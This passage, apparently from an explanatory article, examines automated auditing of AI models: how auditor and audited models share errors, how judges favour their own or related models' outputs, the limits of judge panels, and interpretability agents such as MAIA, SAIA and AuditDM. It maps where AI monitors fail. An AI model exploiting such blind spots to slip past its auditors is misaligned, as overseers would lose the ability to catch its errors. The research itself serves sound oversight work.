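| Right answers accepted | 640 | 700 |
| Right answers rejected | 160 | 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 13 | 60 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 187 | 140 |
| Correct verdicts | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 2.0% | 7.9% |

The auditor with shared errors misses more than four times as many mistakes as the other auditor, but slightly more of its verdicts are correct because it also rejects fewer right answers. Someone choosing between them by verdict accuracy would therefore pick the one that is worse at finding errors.

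The example also shows that independence is a matter of degree. Before the audit, 20 per cent of the answers were wrong. Of the answers that the auditor with shared errors accepts, only 7.9 per cent are wrong, so its approval is still informative. Approval would be uninformative only if the auditor accepted wrong answers as often as right ones, which in this example means a miss rate of 87.5 per cent.

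The second factor in the formula depends on the type of question. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree, and an auditor that also gets half of the 200 wrongly answered questions wrong misses 100 errors. With more options, one third is probably too low even for unrelated models, because some wrong answers are more likely than others. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) found that when vision-language models misclassify images, for example by confusing similar species of birds, 94.2 per cent of their mistakes repeat a confusion already seen on other images. Wrong answers to open questions rarely repeat exactly, but they tend to be close to the truth. The study looked at models repeating their own mistakes, but similar-looking species could also lead two different models to the same wrong answer.

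### Do models make the same mistakes?

The best measurements of shared errors come from models answering questions in text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, the figure used in the example. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random.

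Choosing an auditor from another company helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the four-option data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of the questions that both get wrong. Coming from the same company adds about 2 percentage points. For two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74 per cent. Models from different companies can also be related without their names showing it. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them.

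Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This key overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The reason follows from how the score works:

$$\text{judged accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{same wrong answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

A weak model makes many mistakes that the judge may share, and it is seldom right where the judge is wrong, so its score goes up. A small model audited by a larger model from the same family will therefore tend to look better than it is.

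Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for this. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

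Here *c*_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each samples an answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. *c*_exp is the agreement expected of independent models, where *n* is the number of options and *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities the models assign to the correct option. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

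In the example above, both models are right 80 per cent of the time, so *c*_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. The auditor with shared errors agrees with the audited model on 760 of the 1,000 questions. If we treat each answer as certain, its score is (0.760 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. The auditor with unrelated errors scores 0.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is expected, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only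 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues had found with a different measure. This is a problem for auditing because the strongest models are the obvious choice of auditor, and they may share the most errors with the strongest audited models. The researchers found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, but they don't claim to have established its cause.

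Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same overlap. In *FinGREAT* (2026), which has models classify passages about finance, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 of 483 passages wrong, and 27 of those passages were the same. If their errors were unrelated, they would have shared two or three. When one of these models was wrong, the other was also wrong 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent assumed in the example. Some of the passages may be ambiguous, but there were only two that all 44 models in the test got wrong.

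A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with "decision models", which read a text and a list of criteria and return only probabilities for the permitted verdicts. They examined how three language models had judged the 84 items on which a decision model called Jev was most confidently wrong. The language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. Using more reasoning effort or more expensive language models made little difference.

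"Wrong" in that study means different from the human label. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so an auditor that repeats such an "error" may not have missed anything. Rao and Callison-Burch think this disagreement can't explain all the repeated verdicts, since some were on items where every rater agreed.

Shared training is a plausible cause of shared errors, but this is hard to prove. The Decider's published training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the three judges, but the makers of Jev and the judges don't disclose their training data. The overlap in errors also depends heavily on the task. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), three Llama models all failed on 35.7 per cent of the competition maths problems that at least one of them got wrong, but the equivalent figure for five-digit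 multiplication was only 0.7 per cent. The competition maths figure is based on only 14 problems. Even so, models from one family can evidently make quite different mistakes, so an estimate of overlap from one kind of question may not apply to another.

### Shared encoders and favoured relatives

Vision-language models can also share an image encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP, the benchmark of image pairs on which ThinkLite-VL did so badly. CLIP, then the usual encoder in open models, confuses the images in each pair, while DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, represents them as quite different. The researchers found the pairs by comparing the two encoders, then wrote simple questions about the differences between the images, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

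People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair of photographs only if they answered the questions about both correctly. Guessing would earn credit 25 per cent of the time, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. The questions were also sorted into nine visual patterns, such as orientation and counting. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to do worst on the patterns that CLIP found hard, with correlations above 0.7. An auditor built on CLIP would probably have done worst on the questions these models most often got wrong.

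The correlation of 0.7 is imprecise because it is based on only nine patterns, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports that the encoder version of the test has 15 pairs per pattern, so a single pair changes a score by 6.67 points.

Encoders have become more varied since then. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares many ready-made ones, including MetaCLIP, SigLIP2 and Pixio, and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) includes models whose encoder is trained from scratch. Other researchers have tried to improve CLIP's perception of fine detail with feedback from image-generating models. Two models today may therefore share no encoder.

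But encoders with different names can have the same weaknesses. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested ten CLIP-type encoders, including early versions of SigLIP and MetaCLIP, and the best got only 39.3 per cent of the pairs right. Larger encoders and more training data helped with just two of the nine patterns. DINOv2, which is trained quite differently, detected the differences that CLIP missed, so an auditor with such an encoder might catch errors that one with a newer CLIP would not. Replacing CLIP's features with DINOv2's improved LLaVA's answers about visual details but made it worse at following instructions. Interleaving the visual tokens of both encoders avoided most of that loss.

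Koyama and colleagues' study of captions gives evidence on families of models. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 photographs, and each then scored every caption. A model could give its own captions high scores because it scores all captions highly or because its captions are good. To remove both effects, the researchers standardised the scores each judge gave and then the scores each captioning model received. The adjusted scores measure how much more or less a judge favours a particular model than the other judges do.

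All 12 models favoured their own captions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o showed the least favouritism, with scores of 0.49 and 0.55, and InternVL2.5-8B showed the most, with 3.02. The scores are in standard deviations among the 12 judges, so 3.02 is close to the method's maximum, and they don't measure the favouritism in points. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which had inherited parts of its training data and, in one case, the component that connects the encoder to the language model.

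A model may prefer captions from its own family without sharing that family's mistakes. Earlier work on text found that judges favour wording they would be likely to produce, which could explain much of Koyama and colleagues' result even if the models interpret the images differently. Findings from text-based studies also differ on how common the family preference is. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found it, while *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong sign of it in its three judges. Koyama and colleagues studied only captions, so their result may not hold for answers to questions, let alone for attention maps.

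Unrelated models could also make the same mistake because they share a bias when judging. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that vision-language judges rely too much on language and overrate informative answers. Two such judges might both accept a detailed wrong answer, even if one of them would have described the image correctly. Using an auditor with a different image encoder doesn't help if the auditor ignores the image when it judges.

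### Panels of auditors

A majority vote among several auditors can reduce errors, but real panels are less accurate than they would be if their members' errors were independent. With independent errors, if nine auditors were each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Kohli measured the shortfall with nine language models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct label.

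Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges correlate and used the average correlation, φ̄, to calculate how many independent judges the panel of *k* was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. By this formula, adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02 per cent.

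Picking judges from different families didn't fix this. The three most strongly correlated pairs all mixed families, and the most correlated was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, which is somewhat better, but changing the family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors there either.

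Ambiguous sentences account for part of the correlation, but probably not most of it. On items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. By the same measure, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset. This comparison slightly favours the people, since their own votes determined the correct labels.

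In a study of vision-language models, Koyama and colleagues combined five of their judges into a weighted panel, which showed much less favouritism. InternVL2.5-8B had favoured its own captions by 3.03 when it judged without reference captions, while the panel favoured them by only 0.34. Yet the panel agreed with human ratings hardly better than GPT-4o alone on one test (56.4 against 56.1, where 100 is perfect agreement) and slightly worse on another (59.0 against 61.5). This fits Kohli's results. A panel can cancel a preference that only one member has, but not an error that most members share.

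### Is checking easier than answering?

The miss-rate formula assumes that the auditor answers the question itself. Defenders of automated auditing can reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, so an auditor could catch errors on questions it would have got wrong. Goel and colleagues accept that this may limit their results, though they expect similarity between models to still have some influence.

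For some visual questions, checking an answer is easier than producing one. If a model says there are four baseball players in an image that shows three, and marks where each one stands, the auditor only has to look at four places to find that one is empty. But checking whether a dog has a collar is the same task as answering the question. An explanation can also make the auditor's job harder, since judges in the JUPE benchmark accepted more wrong answers when a plausible explanation came with them.

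Direct tests of how well vision-language models detect errors are not very encouraging. *MMErroR* (2026) gave models flawed chains of reasoning, asked them to identify the type of error, and reports that they are notably worse at this than at producing answers. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025) found that most models seldom notice a false premise on their own but do much better when the prompt tells them to verify it. An auditor always has such an instruction, so it should benefit.

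### Where the regress ends

A stronger reply is that an auditor can be useful even if it is only partly independent. In the example, the auditor with shared errors still caught 140 of the 200 mistakes. The same holds for real data from Kohli's panel, whose majority was right 90.9 per cent of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1 per cent when they didn't. Disagreement therefore helps show where to look more closely, even among models that share many errors.

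We can't judge how much the auditor's agreement tells us without knowing its miss rate, which the auditor can't supply. Having a second model audit the first doesn't solve this, because the second may share the same errors and would need an audit too. This regress ends if at least one audit in the chain relies on something other than a model's output, so the approach isn't inevitably circular, although some critics conclude that it is.

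Questions with known answers, or faults planted on purpose, can provide such a link, because the auditor's misses can then be counted without another judge (provided the auditor didn't learn the answers in training). Fifty known errors would easily distinguish the two auditors in the example, since one would miss about 3 and the other about 15. Kim and colleagues recommend this calibration for every pairing of judge and model, because the same judge can be strict with one model and lenient with a related model.

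An auditor can save only a limited amount of labelling. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. If measuring a model's error rate takes 1,000 labelled answers, such a judge can reduce that to 500 at best.

People can provide many of those labels, and their mistakes at least differ from the models'. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) gave people and models six tests of chart reading and found that the models' error patterns differed reliably from people's. A person is therefore a more independent check than another model on whether a chart or photograph supports an answer. But people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it either.

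Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as painting out the red dot and running the model again to see whether the label changes. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. The paint itself might affect the label, but covering an equally large patch in another corner would test that.

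## Auditors that run experiments

An auditor can itself run an intervention, such as painting out the red dot. It decides what to change, edits the photograph, runs the audited model again and compares the outputs. An auditor that only reads fixed evidence, such as a map or an explanation, can't test its guesses this way.

### Naming features in one pass

Automated feature labelling relies on fixed evidence. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, tried it on MAIRA-2, a vision-language model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. They recorded MAIRA-2's hidden states after a middle layer, each of which is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A single number in such a vector rarely stands for anything recognisable, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder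 is a small network that rewrites the vector as a sum of relatively few entries from a larger dictionary:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the hidden state, and *f* lists how active each dictionary entry, or feature, is. The function σ sets all but the strongest features to zero, and training adjusts the matrices *W* and vectors *b* to bring the reconstruction *x̂* close to *x*. Bouzid and colleagues' autoencoder had 16,384 features, with an average of 256 active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as a pacemaker.

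The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so GPT-4o did. For each feature, it received 50 examples, half with the feature strongly active and half with it inactive, and wrote a short description. A language model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active in 200 other examples. The score was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of predicted activations that were real) with recall *R* (the share of real activations that the model predicted):

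$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Of the 16,384 features, 46 per cent scored below 0.5, which Bouzid and colleagues treat as chance level, and only 1.8 per cent scored above 0.75. Even these scores may overstate how well the names fit. When half the examples are active, a coin flip scores about 0.5, but a name so vague that it seems to fit every example scores 0.67, because its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. The names tended to be vague, with recall consistently higher than precision. Seventeen features got the same description, about comparing current and earlier images.

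Some of the failures stem from the study's method rather than from MAIRA-2. GPT-4o named the features from text alone, because the researchers doubted that general-purpose models could read chest X-rays. The researchers also kept only the last of each X-ray's 1,369 visual tokens. The labelling could therefore easily have missed a feature that responded to a mark in one corner of the film.

A high-scoring name doesn't show how a feature affects the model's output, either. One feature, with an F1 of 0.86, was about reporting findings by telephone. Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 by adding this feature's column of *W*_dec, multiplied by 10, to the hidden states. More than half of the reports changed in unrelated ways, and hardly any changed in the intended way. One steered report added a finding of a collapsed lung, which the original had ruled out, but didn't add any mention of a telephone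 call. Across the features they tested, at most 11.3 per cent of reports changed only as intended. The steering method may partly explain these results.

Newer one-pass methods also use images. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), the naming model receives up to five examples that strongly activate a feature. Adding attention heatmaps typically raised F1 by about 0.2 in early results. The model that scores the names also receives the heatmaps, so some of the gain may come from easier scoring.

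### MAIA and the agent approach

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham et al., 2024) introduces MAIA, which replaces the single pass with a series of experiments. MAIA is GPT-4 Vision with a library of tools for testing other vision models. It writes short Python programs that generate or edit images, run the audited model on them and return the measurements.

When MAIA describes a neuron in an image classifier, it often begins by retrieving the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most. If they show dogs and children in bow ties, the neuron might respond to dogs, children or bow ties. MAIA can then generate images of a dog without a bow tie and an adult wearing one, measure the neuron's activation for each, and revise its description. If only the bow tie activates the neuron, the description should no longer mention dogs.

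The baseline for comparison was MILAN, a one-pass method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). MILAN looks at the image regions *E* in which a neuron is active and searches for the description *d* with the highest pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(d;E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any picture. MILAN never tests its description on a new image, so it cannot separate the dog from the bow tie if they always appear together.

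Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's and MILAN's descriptions of 100 neurons from each of three vision models. A language model turned every description into prompts for images that should or shouldn't activate the neuron, and the researchers generated the images and measured the activations. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three models, and often about as well as descriptions by human experts who used the same tools. None of the three vision models wrote answers.

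MAIA still needed supervision. It sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis or drew conclusions from very little evidence, according to *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from MIT CSAIL, where the researchers worked. To reduce confirmation bias, one of MAIA's tools has a fresh copy of the language model describe the results without access to what MAIA has already tried.

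Experiments also take much more computation than a single pass, so it helps to have fewer features to name. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) narrow a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to the few dozen concepts that a classifier needs and use a MAIA-style agent to name only those. They say that checking the agent's names remains an open problem, and they warn that a classifier may rely on a correctly named concept for the wrong reason.

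### Testing a background, step by step

Suppose a bird detector gives each photograph a score from 0 to 1, and the auditor finds that most of the highest-scoring photographs show beaches. To test whether the detector relies on the background, the auditor instructs an image editor to replace the beach in one bird photograph with a forest and leave the bird unchanged. If the score falls, the new background may be the reason. But the editor may also have blurred the feathers or left artificial edges around the bird, which could lower the score too.

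The auditor therefore needs a control, an edit that should not matter if its hypothesis is right. It can replace the beach with a different beach, which disturbs about as much of the picture but keeps the suspected cue. The scores might look like this:

| Version of the photograph | Score |
|---|---|
| Original beach | 0.90 |
| Forest | 0.45 |
| Different beach | 0.85 |

The forest edit lowered the score by 0.45, but the control lowered it by 0.05, so only 0.40 of the drop seems to come from losing the beach. One photograph could be a fluke, so the auditor repeats the test on *n* photographs and averages the difference:

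$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(x_i^{\text{control}}) - s(x_i^{\text{forest}})\big]$$

Here *s* is the detector's score. Moving forest birds to a beach should raise their scores. The auditor should also check that the editing didn't change each bird, or paste the original bird back in, since a smaller or paler bird could produce the same drop.

This result would show that the background affects the score, but it wouldn't show that this is a mistake. Some birds do live on beaches, so somebody has to decide whether the detector may use that fact.

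The auditor can test a vision-language model's written explanation in the same way, using the probability of the answer "bird" as the score.

### SAIA

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent designed to find the visual attributes a model relies on without being told which ones to test. The auditor is a vision-language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the audited models are image classifiers and object detectors. SAIA can run the audited model on an image, retrieve the real images that score highest, generate and edit images, summarise what several images have in common, and record results in a notebook.

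SAIA starts like MAIA, by proposing and testing hypotheses until it reaches a conclusion. It then runs a step Li and colleagues added, which they call self-reflection. A separate copy of the language model receives the conclusion and writes prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. All 20 include the target object, but only the first ten include the suspected cue. An image generator produces the images, and the audited model scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores and starts another round.

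In one case, SAIA had concluded that a teddy-bear detector gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. In the generated images, the detector gave its highest scores to bears that children were playing with, whether or not the scene was a classroom, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Most audits end after two to four rounds, and a full ten rounds cost about $3.

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues planted dependencies in 130 object detectors. Each consists of an ordinary detector *O* and a second model that checks for the planted attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. If *O* finds the object, the score is

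$$s(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The paper describes α as the multiplier but also says that a higher α means stronger reliance, which is true only if the multiplier is 1 − α. So with α at 0.9, a bird away from the beach keeps a tenth of its score. The 18 types of planted dependency include colours, materials, settings, and the age or gender of a person in the picture.

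The main measure is the share of 20 new images for which a description correctly predicts a high or low score. SAIA beat a MILAN-style method, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools, and the best of ten such agents. However, SAIA revises its conclusions until they pass nearly the same test, which gives it an advantage on this measure. The best-of-ten baseline has some of the same advantage because Li and colleagues chose its answer by the same score. In a more independent comparison, they gave GPT-4 the true description of each planted dependency and asked which of two candidates was closer to it. GPT-4 chose SAIA's description about 60 per cent of the time, a modest improvement over the 50 per cent that would mean no preference.

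Another ten detectors each had two planted attributes. Five gave high scores only when both were present, as with a wooden bench on a beach, and the other five when either was present.

| Planted rule | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both needed | MAIA-style | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Either enough | SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
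| Either enough | MAIA-style | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly on the last five because it stops once it has found one attribute. That can't explain the three cases in which it found neither. A more likely reason is that changing one thing at a time doesn't work well on these detectors. If the auditor moves a wooden bench from the beach to a forest, the score stays high because the bench is still wooden, so the background appears not to matter. The same could happen with a classifier that recognises cats by either the red dot or the face. Painting out the dot would leave the label unchanged, even though the dot alone could produce it.

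The benchmark also includes only detectors with a planted dependency, and SAIA is instructed to find biases. We therefore don't know how often it would report a bias in a sound detector.

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. They then measured average scores on real photographs with and without the cues SAIA had reported.

| Model and target | Reported cue | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
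|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Rear or 45-degree view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences are in the same direction, which Li and colleagues regard as strong support. But for CLIP's teachers the gap shrank from 0.05 to 0.02, and for wine glasses, which the table leaves out, from 0.06 to 0.01. The paper doesn't give the number of real photographs or how much their scores varied, so we can't tell whether gaps this small are reliable. The YOLOv8 gaps are large, but real photographs with and without a crosswalk differ in other ways too. For example, pedestrians away from crosswalks may be smaller or partly hidden. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would be a better test.

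### Training an auditor to find disagreements

*Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents AuditDM, which audits vision-language models that answer questions about images, mainly Google's PaliGemma 2 and Gemma 3. It looks for wrong answers but doesn't investigate their causes. The auditor, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, receives a photograph and writes a new question about it, a command for editing it, or a caption from which an image generator makes a new picture. The audited model and a reference, which is either one other model or a group of other models, then answer the same question.

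Training rewards the auditor with 1 if the answers differ in meaning and 0 if they don't. The auditor makes several attempts at a time, and the training method compares each reward *s* with the average of its group:

$$\hat A = \frac{s - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

If two of eight attempts produce a disagreement, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The two successful attempts get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the auditor becomes more likely to write questions and edits like the successful ones.

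Liu and colleagues tested this on 20,000 pairs of photographs and questions. The trained auditor's versions of these pairs exposed an error in the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 in 91.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 21.4 per cent for the untrained auditor. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers, and people rechecked any disagreements. The auditor also found questions, including some about colours and counting, on which the 28-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 did worse than the smaller model.

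If models disagree on a question with only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to the audited model by assuming that a question makes sense if the reference models agree on its answer, and that the audited model is rarely right when all the reference models are wrong.

In a manual check of 1,000 disagreements, the audited model had made a real error in 81.3 per cent. In another 11.5 per cent, the question was ambiguous and both answers were acceptable, and in the remaining 7.2 per cent, the question couldn't be answered from the image. The assumptions hold in most cases, but almost one in five reported faults was a false alarm. The check didn't separately count cases in which only the audited model was right, so there is no separate figure for the second assumption.

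Oddly, this check found an error rate below 91.1 per cent, even though it covered only disagreements, where errors should be more common than among all attempts. The 91.1 per cent figure may count ambiguous questions as errors whenever the audited model's answer differs from the one on record. In the supplement to its version for CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, *Differences That Matter* adds the ambiguous cases to the real errors and calls 92.8 per cent of the samples valid training signals. That may be reasonable for training a model, but an audit shouldn't count an acceptable answer as a fault.

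The check also can't reveal errors that all the models share, because shared errors produce no disagreement. The auditor gets no reward for finding them, so training steers it away from them. When a single model is audited, its reference group comes from PaliGemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, so the group can include close relatives of that model.

Some outside evidence suggests that the discoveries are useful. Training on AuditDM's examples raised the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3's score on MMBench, a general test with its own answer key, from 67.6 to 75.0. Training on the same photographs without AuditDM raised it only to 69.6.

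### When an edit changes too much

AuditDM's image edits come closest to the background test. In one example, the editor replaced a man's tie with a scarf, and the 28-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 changed its count of people from two to one. The 3-billion-parameter model still counted two, which is a partial control because it suggests that both people remained visible. But there was no second edit of similar size for comparison, so the scarf itself may not have caused the change. The auditor's training also favours edits that produce disagreements, so a few examples don't show how sensitive the model is to ordinary edits.

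Some of these edits are relevant to the questions, although Liu and colleagues present them all as irrelevant. One command replaced the sliced bananas on a piece of toast with blueberries, which changed the right answer to "is this banana toast?" from yes to no. The larger model wrongly kept answering yes, which suggests that it ignored the new evidence, not that an irrelevant detail had swayed it. In another example, the editor gave a skateboarder bright red high-top sneakers, and the model changed its answer about the colour of his socks from black to red. High-tops can cover socks, so the edit may have hidden them.

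AuditDM had trouble recreating diagrams and dense text, and training the audited model on regenerated diagrams made it worse at reading diagrams. An auditor of models that read charts would therefore have to edit the data and redraw the chart with ordinary plotting software.

Generators also have biases. The one Li and colleagues used almost always drew a man when the prompt asked for a person wearing a tie. If a tie detector relies on the presence of a man, these pictures all score high, and the auditor has no low scores to compare them with. SAIA still found this dependency when the researchers deliberately biased the generator, but it needed more rounds when the bias was towards men. In another test, the researchers replaced half of SAIA's prompts with blank ones, which produced pictures unrelated to the experiment. SAIA detected the problem in 80 per cent of the affected trials.

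### Do experiments break the circle?

Experiments remove one source of circular verification because the score comes from the audited model. A bird detector that relies on beaches will give a lower score when the beach is removed from the image, even if the auditor also associates birds with beaches.

However, the auditor chooses which cues to test. Li and colleagues included dependencies that run against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man, and SAIA described these less accurately. They think this is probably because the language model's expectations limit its hypotheses. SAIA would probably also miss the red dot. It retrieves its real images from ImageNet, where cats have no dots in the corner, and the generator won't draw one unless SAIA's prompt includes it. Giving SAIA the classifier's training images would help if it detected the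 dot.

The auditor can also misinterpret accurate measurements. If every generated classroom image contains children, a high score for classrooms could equally reflect a reliance on children. SAIA's second set of images can expose this mistake, but only if some of the images show one cue without the other.

A reported dependency is much stronger evidence than a report of no dependency. Anyone who doubts that a bird detector relies on beach backgrounds can look at the edited image pairs, confirm that the birds are intact and rerun the detector without the auditor. To check a report of no dependency, they would have to think of cues that the auditor didn't try.

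## How to test whether an auditor catches real errors

If an auditor finds no fault in a model, that is only reassuring if the auditor usually finds the faults that exist. Researchers have mostly supported their auditors by showing that the results agree with human ratings or published findings, but an auditor can agree with both and still miss important faults.

### Agreement with people

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people read a saliency map by comparing it with the regions they would have highlighted themselves. In its experiments, one group of participants outlined the regions they thought important for a label, and the average outline was used to model what other participants would infer from an image classifier's maps. Someone who reads maps this way will approve of a map that highlights the cat in a photo even if the map misrepresents the classifier,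 and so will an auditor tuned to match that person's ratings.

Human opinion still carries some information about how a classifier works. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), deleting the regions that people had marked affected a classifier's output much more than deleting random regions of the same size. But some masks that matched the human ones less closely had an even larger effect, partly because they covered more of the picture. Ranking explanations by how well they match human masks can therefore give a different order than ranking them by how much deletion changes the output.

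An auditor can also agree well with people on single cases and still miss the effect that a study is looking for. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies image generators, a vision-language model labelled pictures that people had also labelled. In four of five experiments, it agreed with an individual annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. Yet one difference between experimental conditions fell from 7.9 points in the people's labels to 2.5 points in the model's, and was no longer statistically significant.

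### Agreement with published findings

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an auditor against the work of human experts. The audited models were text-only and ranged from the small GPT-2 and Pythia-160M to LLaMA-7B. Earlier researchers had found circuits, sets of components that together perform a task, in these models. In one task, the prompt describes Mary and John going to a shop and John giving a drink to somebody, and the model should continue with "Mary".

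The agent used Claude Opus 4.1. It received the list of components in each of six circuits and examined the components one at a time. It could look at what an attention head attended to, translate a component's output into likely next words, or replace that output with the one from a different prompt. It averaged about 14 calls to these tools per component. GPT-5, as the judge, then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions.

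The agent often matched the experts, though not consistently. But Claude did about as well in a single pass, given a fixed set of results from the same tools and without running experiments. Either the experiments added little or the score couldn't measure what they added. Haklay and colleagues favour the second explanation, because comparing final descriptions gives an agent no credit for testing and discarding wrong ones.

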